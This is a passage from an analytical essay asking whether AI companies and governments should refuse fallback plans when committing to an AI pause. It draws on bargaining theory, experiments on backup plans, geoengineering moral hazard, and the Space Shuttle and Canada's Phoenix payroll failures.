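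Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that governments understand this risk and mostly avoid tying their hands. They prefer to sink costs, which leaves them free to stay out of the wrong war. If Reiter is right, governments have usually valued that freedom more than the extra credibility of tied hands. The claim concerns commitments to go to war, where a mistake is exceptionally harmful. Some of the book's accounts of Cold War crises also differ sharply from the conventional ones.

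For a company that has promised to pause, staying paused while a rival races ahead corresponds to war. Refusing an escape clause works like Fearon's penalty, because it makes leaving the pause worse for the company. Refusing a failure plan makes staying paused worse, just as a lack of shelters makes war worse. If the defender in the example builds no shelters, and the harm it suffers from war rises from 30 to 45, war is worth −25 to a weak defender. The penalty of 15 is then too small to make it fight, so the lack of shelters makes its threat less believable as well as making failure worse.

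### When both sides commit

Schelling's bargainer gained by committing first, in full view of the other side. But two bargainers may commit at the same time, or without knowing what the other has done. In the economist Vincent Crawford's 1982 model of this situation, each bargainer makes a demand and learns only afterwards how much they would lose by withdrawing it. If the demands are incompatible, each decides whether to back down, and the talks fail if neither does. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) summarises Crawford as showing that some risk of disagreement is unavoidable when large losses from withdrawing are unlikely. If each side thinks the other will probably back down, each is tempted to ask for too much, even though easy withdrawal ought to help them agree.

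Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen studied bargainers who can try to commit at a small cost, in a 2008 model where an attempt may fail. Suppose two sides have 100 to divide, and each attempt holds with probability q, independently of the other. If only one side's commitment holds, that side takes everything. If neither holds, they split the money equally, and if both hold, they get nothing. With q at 0.5 and the small cost left out, one side's average payoffs are:

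| | The other side doesn't try to commit | The other side tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| This side doesn't try | 50 | 25 |
| This side tries | 75 | 37.5 |

Trying is better whatever the other side does, so both try. At q = 0.5, each side then gets an average of 37.5 instead of the 50 it would have had if neither had tried. Their combined loss of 25 comes from deadlock, which happens with probability q squared, or 25 percent. At q = 0.9, the probability of deadlock rises to 81 percent and each side's average payoff falls to 9.5. Both sides still try, because a side that didn't try while the other did would average only 5.

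More reliable commitments therefore lead to more deadlock, until they become perfectly reliable. If a commitment is certain to hold, a side that expects the other to commit gains nothing by doing the same, so it yields if committing has even a small drawback. Ellingsen and Miettinen found that one side can then take everything without conflict, although conflict remains likely in another possible outcome.

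The figure of q squared also assumes that the two commitments hold or fail independently. But the same incident might anger the public in both countries and make it impossible for either government to back down. If their commitments always held or failed together, the chance of deadlock at q = 0.5 would be 50 percent rather than 25 percent.

The timing of commitments also matters. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* points out that the 2008 result concerns sides that can commit only before negotiations begin. Agreement is easier to reach when both sides know the penalty for backing down and can choose to back down. In Dutta's later model, from *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately, even though both can commit.

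People in a laboratory also did better than the theory suggests. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of people divide 12 euros. One person proposed a split, and if the other rejected it, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, both could first commit to a minimum share, simultaneously and irrevocably. In theory, a purely self-interested responder would demand 10 euros and get it. Instead, both responders and proposers committed to about half, even though proposers in theory had nothing to gain by committing. In the late rounds, these pairs lost almost no money to disagreement, whereas pairs who couldn't commit lost a good deal.

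These commitments always held, so the experiment didn't test the uncertainty behind the 2008 result. It also had an obvious fair split. Governments negotiating a pause may have no such split to agree on, particularly if one is ahead in AI and the other wants time to catch up.

Two governments can both keep a promise to pause, but the conditions they attach may be incompatible. One might pass a law against signing any treaty without on-site inspection, while the other promises its public never to admit foreign inspectors. Each hopes to force a concession, and if neither gives way, there is no treaty, even if both would have accepted a compromise. A fallback, such as defences against misuse of other countries' models, would be most useful in that case.

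### A break-even test

Whether refusing a fallback is worth the danger depends on how much the refusal raises the chance of success and how much worse it makes failure. Let p be the chance of success with a fallback, and let D be the amount by which refusing it raises that chance. L1 is the loss if the plan fails with a fallback in place, and L2 is the loss if it fails without one. The expected loss is (1 − p) × L1 with the fallback and (1 − p − D) × L2 without it, so refusal pays only if

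(1 − p − D) × L2 < (1 − p) × L1.

Suppose p is 0.6, L1 is 40 and L2 is 100. With the fallback, the expected loss is 0.4 × 40, or 16. Without it, the expected loss is lower only if the chance of failure is below 16 percent, so refusing the fallback has to raise the chance of success from 60 percent to above 84 percent.

Rearranging the inequality gives a simpler rule:

D / (1 − p) > 1 − L1 / L2.

The left side is the share of failures that refusal prevents, and the right side is the share of the damage that the fallback would prevent. If a fallback would cut the damage by 60 percent, refusing it is worthwhile only if refusal prevents more than 60 percent of failures. The table gives the success rate that refusal has to exceed.

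| Damage the fallback would prevent | If success with the fallback is 20% | If it is 60% | If it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| 10% | 28% | 64% | 91% |
| 60% | 68% | 84% | 96% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% | 99% |

The test gives different results for the three kinds of fallback. In the earlier example of a company's promise to pause, the company had a 30 percent chance of staying paused with a broad escape clause and a 60 percent chance with a plain promise. If any end to the pause counts as a failure, refusing the clause cuts the chance of failure from 70 percent to 40 percent, a reduction of about 43 percent. Refusal is then the better choice unless ending the pause under the clause would do at least 43 percent less damage than breaking the promise. That seems unlikely, because the clause's main effect is to return the company to the race.

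Refusing an endurance plan fails the test because D is negative. In the same example, giving up the pause fund lowered the chance of staying paused from 90 to 60 percent.

Failure plans are the disputed case. If refusing one doesn't make a company more likely to keep its promise, D is zero, and any useful failure plan is worth having. Opponents of such plans then have to show that refusal raises the chance of success in some other way, perhaps by making legislators act with more urgency. If pandemic defences would prevent 60 percent of the damage, and success is 60 percent likely with them in place, refusing them reduces expected damage only if the added urgency raises the chance of success by more than 24 percentage points.

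The calculation leaves out the loss from preparing the fallback. If that loss is 4 in the same units, the expected loss with the fallback rises from 16 to 20, and refusing it is better once the chance of success exceeds 80 percent. The greater the loss from preparation, the easier it is to justify refusing.

Sometimes the loss would be just as large with any fallback as without one, so L1 equals L2. Someone might see the choice this way if they think a failed pause would certainly lead to human extinction, whatever anyone had prepared. The condition then becomes D > 0, so even a tiny improvement in the chance of success justifies refusal.

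But the source of that improvement is less clear. If everyone knows a plan is useless, having it shouldn't tempt its owner to give up, and rivals learn nothing when the owner refuses it. Refusal could still help if other people overrate the plan. A government that wrongly thinks bunkers would save its citizens might try harder to negotiate once it learns that they wouldn't. Refusal could also help if planning takes time and attention away from the main effort.

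The case for L1 = L2 also weakens if the fallback might reduce the damage. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it would halve the damage. L1 is then 95 percent of L2, and refusal has to raise the chance of success from 60 percent to above 62 percent. That gain is small, but anyone arguing for refusal still has to explain how refusing would produce it.

The party that refuses the fallback may also bear only part of the loss. Suppose that in a failure a company would lose 40 with a fallback and 50 without one, while the public would lose 40 with it and 100 without it. If the chance of success with the fallback is 60 percent, the company gains from refusing it when doing so raises that chance above 68 percent, but the public gains only above 84 percent. Between those figures, the company would refuse a fallback that the public would want it to keep. US officials took a comparable gamble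 on the public's behalf in September 2008, when they insisted that no public money would rescue the investment bank Lehman Brothers.

### Preparation as a signal

Preparing for failure can also make a commitment more believable. A state that mobilises its army, for example, spends money it won't get back, as in Fearon's sunk-cost game, but it also becomes more likely to win if war comes. This makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down, so mobilisation also ties the state's hands.

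In a numerical example from Slantchev's lecture, a tough opponent loses 10 by conceding and at most 5 by fighting, so it will fight even a leader who has publicly promised not to back down. If the leader mobilises instead, and this makes war worse for the opponent by 10, the opponent loses at least 11 by fighting, so it concedes. Mobilising makes the leader's threat credible and removes the opponent's reason to resist, which a public promise alone couldn't do.

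Slantchev's 2005 model shows where this can go wrong. A defender values a territory at 0.6 and knows only that its rival's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. In one case, where fighting would do the rival little harm, the defender does best by spending 0.25 on its army. A rival that values the territory below 0.36 stays away, and one that values it above 0.55 mobilises so heavily that the defender gives up. If the rival's value falls between those two, the sides go to war, which happens 19 percent of the time.

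If the defender knew that its rival valued the territory at 0.5, it would spend 0.37, and the rival would back down. Because it doesn't know, it spends less and ends up at war with that rival. Its army is large enough to make it stand firm but too small to make the rival back down. By the time the fighting starts, each side knows that the other is willing to fight. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises and the Price of Peace* (Slantchev 2004), an earlier draft, illustrates this route to war with China's entry into the Korean War.

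Preparation also makes bluffing possible, which may help with Fearon's puzzle. A state can attach any penalty to breaking a public vow without spending money, but it has to pay for soldiers. A strong state therefore limits how many forces it builds up, and a weaker one can sometimes afford to match it. In another of Slantchev's cases, where fighting would do the rival serious harm, 13 percent of the rivals that mobilise are bluffing. The defender still gives up, because the rest would fight.

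Preparing for failure can be the better strategy even when tying hands is possible. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a doctoral dissertation from Purdue University, reached this conclusion by treating mobilisation as a hedge in case deterrence fails. The hedge is worth more when the state is pessimistic about deterrence or averse to risk, or when mobilising would make it much stronger in war. In the break-even calculation, too, a fallback that cuts the loss from 100 to 40 saves 24 on average when success is 60 percent likely, and 48 when it is 20 percent likely. People who expect a pause to fail therefore have the most to gain from a fallback, unless they think none would help.

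Some evidence suggests that observers find useful preparation convincing. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) asked American adults about a country that threatens war over territory. Some read that the country had paid a cost it could never recover, and others that it would pay only if it failed to carry out the threat. A third group read that it had already paid but would get the value back if it carried out the threat, much like a state that builds bomb shelters before a war. A cost of 10 on a scale from 0 to 10 made the threat more believable in every version, but a cost of 2 did so only when the country could recover it by carrying out the threat.

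The respondents were judging an imaginary country, and officials may reason differently. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) tested Fearon's two original signals on members of the Israeli parliament. Both signals worked, but how credible the legislators found them depended on their views of foreign policy.

Only part of this applies to an AI pause. A paused company's pandemic defences can show that it takes the danger seriously, and they reduce the damage if a rival's model helps someone make a pathogen. But unlike an army, which makes war less rewarding for an enemy, these defences don't make racing less rewarding for the rival.

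A preparation also has to make keeping the promise more attractive compared with breaking it. Money set aside for salaries during a long pause does this. A stockpile of idle chips, ready to resume training within a week, does the opposite because it makes leaving the pause easier. The same stockpile could strengthen a conditional pause, in which a company threatens to race if its rival does, by making the threat more believable. But it would also give rivals less reason to believe the company's promise to pause.

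## Do people try harder without a fallback?

Engineers at a company with a stockpile of idle chips may put less work into making a pause succeed if they know that training can resume within a week. A fallback can reduce effort in this way even if rivals never hear about it, because this effect is separate from any effect on credibility.

A simple calculation shows why we should expect a fallback to reduce effort somewhat. Suppose an organisation chooses a level of effort x, from 0 to 1, and its chance of success equals x. It loses 100 × x² through effort and another 100 if it fails. Its total expected loss is lowest at x = 0.5. If a fallback cuts the loss from failure to 50, its best choice drops to x = 0.25, and its chance of success falls from 50 to 25 percent.

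The organisation still benefits from the fallback, because its total expected loss, including the cost of effort, falls from 75 to about 44. But failure may also harm the public. The fallback raises the chance of failure from 50 to 75 percent, so if the public would lose 100 from a failure, the fallback must prevent more than a third of that loss to leave the public better off. An endurance plan increases effort instead. If it cuts the cost of effort by a third, the organisation's best level of effort rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

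When people are protected against a loss, they take less care to avoid it, which economists call moral hazard. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* (2014) gives the example of a shop owner with good theft insurance who is careless about locking up. It also cites studies suggesting that rebel groups take more risks, and more people die, when the rebels expect foreign powers to intervene.

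### Planning where to find another snack

People may slacken for reasons unrelated to such calculations. Shin and Milkman (2016), in *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*, tested whether merely thinking about a fallback makes people try less hard. They offered people at a Midwestern US university an energy bar for doing well at unscrambling sentences. Before the task, a randomly chosen group had to think of other ways to find free food on campus, in case they didn't win the bar. That group then unscrambled fewer sentences than the others.

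Three more experiments with different prizes had similar results. The last column of the table shows the gap between the two groups divided by the typical spread of scores.

| Prize | People in the experiment | Sentences solved after making a backup plan | Sentences solved without one | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An energy bar | 160 | 4.21 | 4.48 | 0.3 |
| Skipping a five-minute task | 119 | 6.67 | 7.23 | 0.6 |
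| Skipping a five-minute task (repeat) | 368 | 6.80 | 7.14 | 0.3 |
| An extra dollar | 134 | 2.38 | 3.32 | 0.5 |

Both groups in the first experiment could find free food on campus equally easily, so the planners differed only in having thought about a fallback. In the last experiment, Shin and Milkman asked people afterwards how much they had wanted the dollar. Those who had made a backup plan rated their desire 0.6 points lower on a seven-point scale, which accounted for about a quarter of the gap in performance. They reported no more distraction than the others. The timing is a weakness, because people who had just done badly may have told themselves that they never much wanted the money.

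The two middle experiments each had a third group. In one experiment, this group read a ready-made list of ways to save five minutes, and in the other, it listed things to do with five spare minutes. Neither group did noticeably worse than people who went straight to the task, so the harm seems to come from working out one's own response to failure.

Independent replication matters more than usual here because most of these differences only just reached statistical significance. If the true gap is 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment the size of the first would detect it only about half the time, so four successes in a row involved some luck.

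Shin and Milkman also define a backup plan more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. It serves a different goal and is used only after the first goal is out of reach. For a doctoral student who wants an academic job, applying to Google is a backup plan, but applying to a second kind of university department isn't, because it serves the original goal. Earlier research had found that extra routes to a goal increase commitment to it, and a further study by Shin and Milkman found both this effect and the effect of backup plans. By their definition, campaigners for an AI pause have a second route to their goal if they draft a state law in case a federal one stalls, and a backup plan if they prepare to survive a continuing AI race.

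Shin and Milkman expected fallback plans to do harm only where effort largely determines the outcome. Preparing for disappointment does little harm to someone hoping to get rich on the stock market, and may help them judge the risks more realistically.

### Having a backup and reaching for it

*First Evidence for “The Backup Plan Paradox”* (Napolitano and Freund, 2017) found that merely having a fallback did little damage. In a simulated negotiation, people tried to persuade a chemical company to build a cleaner factory. They could prepare up to three lines of argument by reading about them, and then had to pick the right statement in each of seven rounds. Those who prepared more than one line got an average of 3.92 rounds right, compared with 4.82 for those who prepared only one.

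Part of that gap came from the task's design. People could read only seven pieces of information, so each one they read for a backup left them less prepared to use their main argument. When Napolitano and Freund let another group read up to 21 pieces, the gap shrank (4.21 against 4.67). People also chose whether to prepare a backup, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

Two more experiments removed that choice. In one, 204 people negotiated with or without a second line of argument. In the other, 160 people threw ping-pong balls into a bucket, and most of them had tennis balls in reserve.

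| Task | Score with a backup | Score without one | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, out of 7 | 4.42 | 4.66 | 0.16 |
| Throwing balls, out of 10 | 3.17 | 3.49 | 0.16 |

Neither gap was statistically significant, but both were in the same direction as Shin and Milkman's results, and the experiments were too small to rule out an effect of 0.3. The experiments also gave people a ready-made backup, which may be no more harmful than reading somebody else's list.

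In these experiments, people with a backup did worse when they used it. Negotiators who switched arguments got 3.93 rounds right, while those who had a second argument but never switched got 5.10. People who thought highly of their backup switched more often, even after controlling for the previous round's result, so poor results may not fully explain the switching. In another task, people who used a crib sheet felt they had put more work into making it than those who left theirs alone, although they had spent no more time on it. A company that has put great effort into a plan for resuming training may be similarly inclined to use it.

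*On the Use and Usefulness of Backup Plans*, a 2016 theoretical article by Napolitano and Freund, allows that a backup plan can be either a safety net that helps people pursue a goal or a needless use of resources that makes them less willing to persist.

Whether a fallback helps or hurts may depend on how well the first plan is going. Mlynski and Mueller (2024) followed 345 first-semester students at a German university, some of whom saw staying at home with children as an alternative if their careers failed. Among students with serious doubts about continuing their studies, those with a stronger family alternative lost more commitment over the semester. Among students with few doubts, a stronger alternative was not linked to lost commitment and predicted higher grades. The students were not assigned their alternatives, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. If the same holds for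 companies, a fallback would do little harm while a pause was going well and the most harm when the company was already thinking of giving up.

Mlynski and Mueller also cite an experiment by Nijenkamp and colleagues (2016), in which people set aside less time to study for an exam if they could retake it. A retake is more like an escape clause than a failure plan, because it excuses the first failure instead of limiting the resulting harm.

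### Founders who kept their day jobs

The experiments lasted minutes and offered small prizes, whereas starting a business takes years and can cost founders their savings. Founders are often told that they have to commit fully to succeed. *Should I Quit My Day Job?* (Raffiee and Feng, 2014) compared people who left a job to start a business with people who started one while employed and resigned later.

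Raffiee and Feng used data from a US government survey that has followed 12,686 people since 1979, when they were between 14 and 22 years old. In the years they studied, 1994 to 2008, 1,093 of these people had 2,198 spells of full-time self-employment. About a fifth of the spells came after a period of combining self-employment with a paid job. People gave up full-time self-employment at a 33.3 percent lower rate in those spells than in the others.

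If, for example, a fifth of the founders who resigned at the start gave up each year, about 14 percent of those who kept their jobs at first would give up each year. After five years, 48 percent of those who kept their jobs at first would still be running their businesses, compared with 33 percent of those who resigned at the start.

But the study counts only founders who eventually resigned, and only from the day they did, so it leaves out anyone whose side business collapsed while they still had a salary. Founders who started on the side and resigned later had already seen some sign that their business might work, while many of those who resigned at once would soon find out that theirs wouldn't. Giving up self-employment also isn't always a failure, since some founders will have left for something better.

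Raffiee and Feng argue that the waiting period helped because founders learned about their idea and their own abilities. They found a larger advantage among people who had started businesses before, which fits that account because experienced founders should be better at judging what they learn. They also looked for hidden differences between the two groups and found no sign of any, which makes it less likely that the founders who waited had better ideas from the beginning, but doesn't rule it out. However, people who were more averse to risk were less likely to resign straight away.

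The result is weaker evidence about effort than it first appears, because every founder in the comparison had given up their salary by the time measurement began. It supports keeping a fallback until there is evidence that the main plan can work, but it doesn't show that founders work as hard while they still have a fallback.

### Does a technical fix weaken support for cutting emissions?

Climate policy is a closer parallel to AI safety. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. It wouldn't remove the greenhouse gases causing the warming, so it resembles a fallback plan for a world that hasn't cut emissions enough. Many people worry that even discussing it will make those cuts less likely.

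Experiments on the public have mostly not found that learning about geoengineering makes people do less to cut emissions. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, let more than 650 people in Germany buy carbon offsets. Those who had first learned about reflective particles bought more, apparently because the technology alarmed them. Merk and Wagner (2023), in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, ran an experiment with about 340,000 people on Facebook. Messages about geoengineering had about the same effect as ordinary climate messages on people's willingness to support a large American environmental group, except when the messages used extreme wording or came from extreme sources.

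These studies test what individuals do after reading something. In a real crisis, people also have to guess what others will do, and one country might use the technology without anyone else's consent. Cherry, Kroll, McEvoy and colleagues (2023), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, studied this problem using a group game with real money. Players could invest in preventing climate damage, and on average they invested more in prevention in games where they could also deploy geoengineering. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, also found that the threat of a risky technology can make players cooperate more.

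A fallback that frightens people can therefore increase effort. If they expect it to be dangerous or to fall into careless hands, they may work harder to avoid needing it. The calculation at the start of this section left out this effect because a fallback there always made failure less painful. Plans for an uncontrolled AI race might have the same effect on voters if they described honestly how bad the race would be.

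Studying a fallback can also show that it doesn't work. *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a proposal to fertilise the ocean with iron so that plankton would absorb carbon dioxide. Critics feared that field trials would create moral hazard. Instead, more than a dozen trials raised doubts about the method and its side effects, and policymakers turned to other ways of removing carbon. Fewer than a tenth of the experts who favour using several removal methods now think iron fertilisation should be one of them. A government that refused to run the trials might have kept counting on iron fertilisation as a fallback.

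None of this tests what happens when organised interests use the idea of geoengineering. Before the Facebook experiment, Wagner had argued in a policy brief, *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, that the crowding-out effect is clearly real and that vested interests will cite geoengineering as another reason to do too little about climate change. The brief still supported research into geoengineering. An oil company can slow a climate bill without changing the average citizen's mind, so an experiment on citizens could find no effect even if Wagner's prediction about vested interests is correct.

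### Can ignorance of the difficulty help?

The economist Albert Hirschman extended the case against preparing for trouble in *The Principle of the Hiding Hand* (1967). He argued that people underestimate their own ingenuity, so they would turn down many worthwhile projects if they knew how hard those would be. If they also underestimate the difficulties, they start anyway, and then have to be creative because they are already committed.

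Hirschman's best-known example was a paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, that relied on nearby bamboo forests. Several years after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died, as it does once every several decades. The managers found bamboo elsewhere in the country and began looking for other plants to pulp, and the mill ended up with a more varied supply. Hirschman suggested that the planners might never have built the mill if they had foreseen the loss of the bamboo.

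Hirschman drew the idea from eleven projects financed by the World Bank. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested it on 2,062 projects in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2016). They reasoned that if Hirschman was right, projects that went over budget should usually have produced unexpected benefits that outweighed the overrun. Only about a fifth of the projects fitted that pattern. In the rest, the planners had been too optimistic overall, often about benefits as well as costs.

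Lavagnon Ika, a scholar of project management, objected in 2018 that this kind of test attacks a straw man. Hirschman was interested in how people solve unexpected problems, and comparing forecast and actual costs and benefits leaves most of that out. The objection has some force, because a project that ran 40 percent over budget might have run 80 percent over if its managers had been less inventive, and the data can't show which projects would have done worse without that inventiveness.

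Even so, the test undermines the practical advice that people might take from Hirschman. Necessity may well make managers inventive, but planners can't count on that to make up for what they failed to foresee. The test also provides no direct evidence about fallbacks, because the data don't record which projects had one. The histories of individual engineering projects are more useful for that question.

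### From individuals to companies and states

An organisation can assign the main plan and the backup to different people. Scientific American's *Having a "Plan B" Can Hurt Your Chances of Success* recommends this, and suggests that leaders might even keep the backup work secret. For a company trying to prove its commitment to a pause, secrecy would be a poor choice, since a leak could discredit its other promises. Secrecy may also be unnecessary, because the people who read somebody else's list of alternatives in Shin and Milkman's experiment knew that alternatives existed and worked just as hard.

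Separate teams still compete for money and attention, especially in small organisations. OpenAI could assign ten people to pandemic defences without weakening its work on safeguards. A campaign group with ten employees would have to drop other work, much as people in Napolitano and Freund's first negotiation study had to read less about their main argument to prepare a backup. The objection that fallback planning takes effort away from the main plan is therefore stronger for a small group than for a large company.

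The effect of a fallback also depends on how much effort can change the outcome. Shin and Milkman's reasoning implies that fallback planning does less harm when people have little control over the outcome, as with a global pause, which depends largely on rivals and governments. But a company can build safeguards faster by trying harder. Anthropic has described its own safety policy as a way to motivate that work, and an easy escape clause could weaken the motivation by reducing the consequences of being late.

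A state's effort to secure a treaty, unlike a student's effort to earn a dollar, depends on ministries, companies and voters who disagree with each other. A fallback may help the faction that never wanted the treaty. Officials who oppose an AI pause could cite new cyber defences as proof that the country doesn't need a pause, even while its negotiators work as hard as before. The laboratory studies of motivation can't measure that risk, and Wagner's warning about vested interests is a better guide to it.

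Leaders can also overestimate how much others will slacken if there is a fallback. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022), one player in each group acted as policymaker and could use geoengineering. The others, as citizens, decided how much to contribute to preventing a simulated disaster. Citizens kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop and so withheld a fallback that would have left everyone better off.

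## How have large projects without a fallback turned out?

Fear that a fallback will weaken the main plan has influenced real projects as well as laboratory games. In 1984, NASA tried to stop the Air Force from buying backup rockets, partly because it expected them to take business away from the Space Shuttle. Two years later, the Shuttle Challenger broke apart during launch, and the United States had almost no other way to put its largest satellites into orbit.

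Other projects have done well without a fallback. The engine that lifted Apollo astronauts off the Moon had no backup, and neither did hundreds of parts of the James Webb Space Telescope. These projects differed from the Shuttle mainly because their managers could allow more time and testing before everything depended on a single plan.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA designed the Shuttle as a reusable spacecraft that would replace expendable rockets, which fly only once. In 1978, President Jimmy Carter decided that all American satellites would eventually fly on it. *Assured Access*, by Pete Aldridge, describes that decision and the Air Force's attempt to undo it. Aldridge argued the Air Force's case as its under secretary during the dispute, so his account takes a side, but it draws on official letters and testimony as well as memory.

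Carter's advisers expected a Shuttle launch to cost about a third as much as the launch of an expendable rocket. That forecast and their others were far too optimistic.

| | Forecast in the 1970s | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttles in the fleet | 5 | 4 |
| Preparation between flights | 7 days | About 60 days |
| Flights a year | About 55 | 9 in 1985 |
| Cargo to low orbit | 65,000 pounds | Nearly 20 percent less |

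Some of this optimism was deliberate. In a 1983 memo that Aldridge quotes, NASA's deputy administrator admitted that the agency had inflated its flight forecasts to make each flight look cheaper.

Giving up the other rockets was partly a way to win political support. Pentagon leaders believed that Congress would pay for the Shuttle only if national security depended on it, so they overruled colleagues who wanted to keep an alternative. Aldridge recalls that Congress then refused to approve any future military satellite that could fly on anything else. This resembles the tactic Schelling described, in which giving up a fallback works by changing what other people do. Abandoning expendable rockets could help secure money from Congress, but it couldn't make the Shuttle fly more often or more safely.

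The plan did include a temporary backup, since manufacturers would keep making expendable rockets for two years after the first Shuttle launch. That backup became less useful as engineers redesigned satellites for the Shuttle. NASA charged customers by the length of cargo bay they used, so satellites became shorter and wider. They also became too heavy for the existing expendable rockets. By the early 1980s, the country would have had no backup for its largest satellites even if it had kept all of those rockets in production.

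In January 1984, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wrote to President Reagan that relying on the Shuttle alone had been a "serious mistake". The Air Force wanted to launch two large expendable rockets a year, alongside eight to ten military Shuttle missions. *What's Up in Space*, a February 1986 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described considerable resistance in Congress to buying even a few rockets.

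One of NASA's two main objections was about cost. Suppose the Shuttle fleet costs $2 billion a year to run, however often it flies. With 20 flights a year, each has to cover $100 million. If two flights move to other rockets, each remaining flight has to cover about $111 million, and the higher price might drive away more customers. A fallback can therefore harm the main plan by taking business from it, even if nobody loses confidence or works less hard.

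NASA also objected that buying a backup would signal doubt about the Shuttle, which had never failed. But by March 1984 the Shuttle had flown only ten times. It had two fatal accidents in 135 flights in all. A vehicle with that accident rate has an 86 percent chance of completing its first ten flights safely, so ten successes were weak evidence that the country could do without a backup.

NASA and the Air Force reached an agreement in February 1985. The Air Force would buy ten expendable rockets as a fallback, to fly from 1988, and would use a third of all available Shuttle flights for the next ten years. That commitment eased much of NASA's worry about losing business. But they also agreed to work towards 24 Shuttle flights a year, more than twice as many as the fleet flew in 1985.

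### What the missing backup did before and after Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, found that the launch schedule had been more than NASA could handle. The nine flights of 1985 had already strained the agency, and it had planned 15 for 1986. It should have had 50,000 spare parts in stock by then but had only 32,000, because it had put off buying them to save money. To prepare Challenger, technicians took 45 of about 300 required parts from other Shuttles, and each removal risked damaging something. Managers also held the main review of Challenger's readiness while the previous mission was still in orbit.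 That mission's boosters also had O-ring damage, but inspectors found it too late for managers to consider it in the review.

Relying on one type of vehicle made the schedule harder to relax. Military, scientific and commercial customers were all waiting for the same four Shuttles, so changing one flight meant changing others. When one company asked to postpone its satellite launch by about three months, NASA had to make major changes to the cargo of four flights.

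The Presidential Commission found that the officials who approved the launch didn't know about the recent O-ring problems, or that engineers at the booster's manufacturer still opposed launching in the cold. Had those officials known all the facts, they would very probably have waited, so the accident itself shouldn't be blamed on the lack of a backup. The Commission found no sign that anyone outside NASA had pressed for a launch. It also thought that NASA might have coped with the schedule if it had insisted on its old, exacting safety procedures. A backup would have taken some pressure off the Shuttle, but it could also have added some by making NASA compete to keep its customers.

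The damage after the accident is much easier to attribute to the lack of a fallback. NASA did not fly another Shuttle for 32 months. The Air Force had warned that losing one Shuttle would remove a quarter of the country's launch capacity, but all four Shuttles used the same boosters, so losing one grounded the whole fleet. A Titan 34D, the Air Force's largest existing rocket, had failed in August 1985, and another exploded in April 1986. The backup rockets the Air Force had fought for were still years from their first flight.

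By the summer of 1988, at least two dozen national-security satellites were waiting in storage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Recovery in Space*. The Air Force then sought nearly 100 new unmanned rockets, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported, and one outside specialist thought it was buying more rockets than it had satellites to launch.

The backup was worth having, but it came too late because a large rocket takes years to build and Aldridge's side won the argument only 11 months before the accident. Many preparations for a failed AI pause, such as vaccine factories, would also take years. A government that refuses to plan for failure and then changes its mind in a crisis may have to wait that long for the protection it wants.

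### Canada's Phoenix payroll system

Canada's government gave up a working payroll system because most of the savings it expected from a new one came from cutting staff. A computer system called Phoenix replaced the 40-year-old system, which paid about 290,000 federal employees in 2016. Between 2012 and early 2016, the government also moved the payroll work of 46 departments and agencies to a single centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. It eliminated about 1,200 payroll positions and created 550 at the centre. The government expected these changes together to save C$70 million a year.

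The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) reports that officials overestimated how many employees' files each payroll adviser at the Miramichi pay centre could handle. They expected 200, and then 400 once Phoenix was running, but by July 2015 they knew that an adviser could handle only about 150. At that rate, the centre could manage roughly 69,000 files. It already had 92,000, and officials still planned to send it another 92,000.

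The project also had little room for delays or higher costs. In 2012, IBM estimated that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build, but the approved budget was $155 million. Instead of asking for more money, the managers removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay. They had planned to try Phoenix in one department first, but in June 2015 they found serious defects and cancelled the trial because rescheduling it would have delayed the launch.

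In January 2016, 14 departments and agencies raised significant concerns about Phoenix. The officials responsible for it told a meeting of senior civil servants that waiting would be risky too, partly because the government lacked the money and advisers to keep the old system going. Earlier cuts had removed the fallback, and officials were now giving its absence as a reason to launch a system that wasn't ready.

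Less than two weeks before the launch, the consulting firm Gartner recommended starting with a few departments that had simple payrolls and running the old system alongside Phoenix. The managers went ahead without considering this advice. They probably could not have followed it in full by then, because so many experienced advisers had left.

The Phoenix pay system had a contingency plan. The plan mostly covered the software not working at all, but the software ran and paid people the wrong amounts. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, the government would keep using Phoenix while staff fixed the problem. The plan didn't name the people who would make the fixes, and nobody had tested it. It gave employees almost no protection.

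By June 2017, errors had left more than $520 million in pay outstanding, including both overpayments and underpayments. About half of the employees had an error in their pay on one date that April.

Estimates of the cost cover different things, so they can't simply be added together:

- A senior official estimated that the government had spent about $5.1 billion on processing the backlog of errors, Duggan (2025) reported for the Canadian Press. That is about 73 years of the savings that Phoenix was supposed to produce.
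- The Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25 ($ millions)* puts spending in that year alone at $937.5 million. This includes some ordinary payroll work but leaves out damages and other claims against the government.
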